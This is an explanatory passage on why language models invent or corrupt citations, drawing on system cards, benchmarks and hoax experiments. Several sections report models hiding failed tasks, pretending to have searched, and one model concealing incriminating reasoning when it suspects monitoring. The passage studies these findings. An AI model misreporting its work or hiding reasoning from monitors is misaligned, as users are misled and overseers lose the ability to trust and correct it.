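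Later system cards cover a wider range of false statements, including a model's claims about its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often models concealed the problem when they were given tasks that they could not complete.

| Task | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question with a web browser that does not work | 61% | 11% |
| Answering a question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
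| Completing a programming task with an obstacle that makes it impossible | 47% | 17% |

The test with the broken browser is the closest to inventing a source. It is also clearer evidence of knowledge than the brownie example, because the browser's failure was visible in the text the model was working from. Readers can therefore establish that the model had the information without interpreting its reasoning.

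OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The lower rates therefore support the explanation based on rewards, though the tests may be too similar to the training to show how the model behaves on other tasks. On SimpleQA, without web access, the share of false answers fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for GPT-5 Thinking. Training a model to report a visible failure evidently does much less to prevent errors about facts it has not learned.

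OpenAI also monitored reasoning in conversations chosen to represent real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In a validation test, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. The deception rates are not comparable with those for o1-preview, because the conversations were different and the definition of deception was broader. The company does not report a separate rate for invented references. GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in only one category, deciding not to cite sources when instructed to do so. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite.

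OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a check for a behavior labeled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". According to a passage from OpenAI quoted by Jayjader, an online commenter, the behavior arose in GPT-5.1 because a fault in training rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to do calculations in the browser while behaving as if it had searched, and this accounted for most of its deceptive behavior at release. The behavior misrepresented the research behind an answer rather than a particular reference.

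### Written reasoning as evidence

A remark in a model's reasoning is good evidence of what the model knew only if it reflects information about the case at hand. Models may have learned to write "I cannot access the internet" whenever someone asks for sources, whether or not they remember any. Researchers could test this by comparing how often the remark precedes real and invented references. If it were equally common before both, the remark would show that the model had information about its tools but not about the particular reference.

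The absence of such a remark is even weaker evidence. According to the newsletter Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. A model with this ability could presumably also recognize a doubtful reference without mentioning it.

Models might also change what they write when someone is monitoring them. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking was very bad at controlling its written reasoning. When told to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters, for example, it succeeded in 0.3% of cases in which the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. But Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can deliberately hide incriminating information and seems more likely to do so when it suspects that someone is watching.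 OpenAI acknowledges that this makes written reasoning a less reliable way to detect misaligned behavior. Similar figures for newer models would therefore be harder to interpret than those for o1, which probably had little control over its written reasoning.

Researchers can partly check whether a model knows that a citation is false by examining its internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted in the blog post *The worst of us*, describes features associated with concealment that were active when early versions of the model took deceptive actions. Anthropic concludes that these versions were aware of the deception even where their written reasoning was ambiguous. The cases involved actions rather than citations, and the conclusion depends on whether the features were labeled correctly. Probes like those Chen's team trained on false references may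 also detect information that the model cannot use.

Another approach is to ask the model afterwards. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it had broken its instructions, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If a model confessed to inventing a reference, it would know this in the sense that it would tell someone who asked. But the confession would not show what information the model had while writing, because it might have identified the invention only by rereading its answer, much as GPT-4 could reject titles it had just made up.

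## Whether search and stronger models remove false citations

If models write false citations because they lack the facts, a search tool that supplies the facts should remove most of the errors. If the cause is that training rewards guessing, stronger models may know more but still guess when they don't know. Search tools and much stronger models are now available, so researchers can check these predictions.

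### Bibliographic records with search switched on

Search had a good chance of succeeding in Rao and Callison-Burch's test of bibliographic records. They gave the models a real paper's title and first author and asked for its record in BibTeX, a format for building reference lists. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched the web for 97.4% of the records. Because every prompt named a real paper, the test measures corrupted citations, not fabricated ones.

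The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the records were right in every detail.

| Detail | All papers | Much-cited papers | Papers from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
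| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The models could copy the first author and the title from the prompt, so their accuracy on those details is weak evidence of what they know or can find. When the scoring required every author's last name, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Most title errors were small formatting differences, so the figure of 50.9% probably understates the share of records that an editor would accept. The models rarely invented details outright, as only 1.8% of all details and 4.5% of page numbers had no identifiable source.

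Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper but then writes the record from memory instead of copying it. They can't confirm this, because the search tools don't show whether a detail came from a web page or from the model's weights. GPT-5 wrote 49 records from memory, without searching, and got 85.1% of their details right, though 48 of the 49 were for much-cited papers.

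Search helped some models much more than others. On the newest papers, Gemini got 83.4% of the details right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude. Gemini's accuracy was only 9.7 points lower on these papers than on much-cited ones, while Claude's was 38.7 points lower. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per record and Gemini eight, so the amount of searching doesn't explain the difference. Google's search tool may have covered the newest papers better. Gemini's result supports the explanation that models make these errors because the facts are rare, since most of the disadvantage of unfamiliar papers disappeared when search worked well.

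### Copying a record instead of writing one

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two ways of using a possible remedy, a small program called clibib. It takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the publisher's record from bibliographic databases, so no language model writes the record.

In the one-step version, the model searched the web, found an identifier and called clibib itself. Google's software did not allow this arrangement for Gemini. With clibib, GPT-5 got 69.2% of its records right in every detail, up from 46.1% with search alone, and Claude got 70.4% right, up from 53.0%. The models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the details they had previously got right.

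In the two-step version, clibib ran separately, and the model only corrected its earlier record against the database record. Across all three models, the share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct details. The researchers conclude that separating search from revision works better.

The two-step version had an advantage in this comparison, however, because clibib looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own files. In the one-step version, the model had to find the identifier itself. This probably explains why, of the details that GPT-5 had taken from the wrong work, clibib corrected 57.1% in the two-step version but only 15.1% in the one-step version. A success rate of about 70% is the better estimate for someone who starts with only a title and an author.

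The researchers also used clibib to build the answer key, which could have inflated the gains. But the gains were larger in the subjects where they checked the key against independent databases, so this overlap is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

An earlier experiment by Szeider, which Rao and Callison-Burch describe, had a similar result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions and supply their bibliographic records. With web search alone, 28.2% of the records were perfect, compared with 82.7% when the system exported them directly from a database. Lack of information cannot fully explain such errors, because a model that has found the right paper can still get its record wrong.

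### From invented works to unsupported claims

A model that takes its references from search results has little need to invent a work, but it still has to judge whether each work supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose a user asks whether night work causes dementia, and the search finds only the hypothetical article by Orlov and Reyes on word recall in nurses. The model can write from memory that night work causes dementia and attach a working link to the article.

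A model may cite a source it did not use to write its answer. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, mention an estimate that systems with retrieval add as many as 57% of their citations after generating the answer. Such a citation supports the claim only if the model happens to find a source that agrees with what it has already written.

In an early test in 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University studied legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search large collections of real cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. They were more reliable than GPT-4 without such a search, but far less reliable than the companies had advertised. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so an answer could count even if every case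 it cited was real.

A newer legal test penalizes this kind of error directly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also describes the company's version of a test by the legal software firm Harvey. This version has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

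In the study of medical chatbots by Liu, Jin and colleagues, about 0.3% of the citations led to no publication. In *OpenBioRQ*, even the lower estimate of unsupported citations was 7.6%, about 25 times as high. The tests used different models and questions, so the ratio is only a rough indication, but it is large enough to suggest that checking whether references exist now misses most of the faulty citations in such systems.

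Evidence from news is similar. According to a summary on Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. That figure covers misrepresentation in general, so it does not show how often a cited article failed to support a sentence.

### When a citation in the prompt misleads

Retrieval is based on the assumption that models do better when they have sources. Khurana and colleagues tested whether a citation without any text from the source changes how models respond to a claim. They attached either a real or an invented citation to each of 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation consisted of an author's name, a publication and a year. An invented one might read, "According to Tanaka et al. (Journal of Marine Physics, 1998),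 the answer is sodium."

Seven models responded to the claims with and without citations, four of them on a smaller sample. Another model, Qwen3-8B, used the correct answers to judge whether each response contained a hallucination. The table shows the results for true claims.

| Model | Error rate without a citation | Error rate with an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% |
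| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

All seven models made more errors when a true claim came with an invented citation. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of them, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Khurana and colleagues attribute this to deference to authority, but their results for false claims don't fit that explanation for every model. Invented citations lowered the error rates of Llama, Claude and GPT on false claims, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama, whereas deference would have led them to accept more false claims. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, which reduced their errors on false claims but increased them on true ones. Deference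 fits the two Gemma models and Phi-4 better, since they also made more errors on false claims, though the increase was at most 4.6 points. DeepSeek's error rate on false claims hardly changed.

Other details also fit suspicion of citations better than deference to them. The prestige of the publication made no consistent difference, although deference should presumably make a model more likely to accept a claim when the cited journal is famous than when it is obscure. Citations from an unrelated field generally did more harm than citations from the right field, as expected if an odd source makes a claim look dubious. Legal claims were the least affected.

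The paper also reports that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but its figures contradict this. Gemma 3 4B erred on 42.2% of false claims with no citation, far more than the 24.1% in the table, and DeepSeek shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. The experiment also has limited relevance to search, because a search tool normally gives the model a passage to read as well as a name and a year.

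### A disease planted in the literature

Having the text of a source doesn't help a model if the text is false. In 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened skin around them. They described it in a blog post and two papers on a preprint server.

Anyone who read the papers could have spotted the hoax. The lead author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for help from a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls the false information painfully obvious. Yet according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several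 popular chatbots might have suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, to a user with sore, itchy eyes. Microsoft Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light.

People made the same mistake. An article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted the article in March 2026. *Nature* reported on the experiment in April, and several chatbots then began to give corrected answers.

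A chatbot that cited one of these preprints would have given a real reference with the right details that supported the claim, but Gemini's causal claim was still false. Imitation explains this case well, since the models repeated claims in the available text. The rarity of the topic also partly explains it. Only a few documents mentioned bixonimania, and at first all of them came from the hoaxers, so neither the training text nor a search would have turned up a contradiction. The reported answers don't show whether each chatbot learned about the disease in training or through search, or how often models accept false sources.

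### What stronger models know and how often they guess

To find out whether stronger models guess less, researchers need a test that measures knowledge and guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it allows no tools, so models have to answer from memory.

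Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly defines it as the share of all answers that are wrong. The article also reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all answers. Under the correct definition, the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions (88% of the remaining 46%).

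Accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together, even when a model makes fewer mistakes. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20/50 = 40% |
| Newer model | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15/25 = 60% |

The newer model makes five fewer mistakes, but it abstains on a smaller share of the questions that it can't answer correctly.

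The table below gives current models' scores on version 1.1, taken from Artificial Analysis' results page, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The company also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Approximate figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
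|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Between about 65% and 79% | 59% | About 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which abstains far more often. How much a model has learned is therefore separate from how readily it abstains. Carbon's figures are for its high reasoning setting; at the medium setting, its hallucination rate was only 4%. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%, though it is small enough that it must store comparatively little knowledge.

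Both ways of raising the rate occur in practice. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but the share of wrong answers also rose, from about 2% to about 5%. A comparison of two earlier Claude models on the original version of the test shows how a small change in errors can produce a large change in the rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%:

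Fable 5: 63.6% × (100% − 65.4%) = 22.0%

Fable 5.1: 72.6% × (100% − 67.2%) = 23.8%

The extra correct answers and extra wrong ones cancelled out, so the net score did not change. Someone who considers a false answer worse than no answer would prefer the older model.

Models' knowledge has clearly grown. The highest accuracy on the test was 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first, and is now 79%. The real gain is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since made the test harder by removing questions that models had largely mastered.

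Hallucination rates have followed no such trend. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes June rates for three of the stronger models at the time: 86% for GPT-5.5, 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, the net score improved by 7 points but the hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The rate also rose between two OpenAI models, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

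Google's rate fell instead, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The change of questions can't explain a drop that large, and neither can knowledge, since Argon's accuracy is moderate. The scores show that a capable model doesn't have to guess, though we can't tell from them what Google did. The drop fits the explanation from rewards, which attributes guessing to choices made in training. It also fits the explanation from failed recognition if Google improved the model's ability to detect what it doesn't know.

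Stronger models have also improved at formal causal reasoning, as the Corr2Cause results show, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test causal judgment. It also doesn't ask for lists of references, and because it bans tools, it is a poor guide to assistants that search. It is relevant to references that a model writes from memory.

For false citations, the hallucination rate may matter more than the overall share of wrong answers, because people often ask for sources on subjects where a model can answer few questions correctly. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon can each correctly answer only 10% of the questions in an obscure field, and each model's hallucination rate is unchanged. Fable would then give false answers to about 51% of the questions and Carbon to about 10%, even though Fable answers more questions correctly overall.
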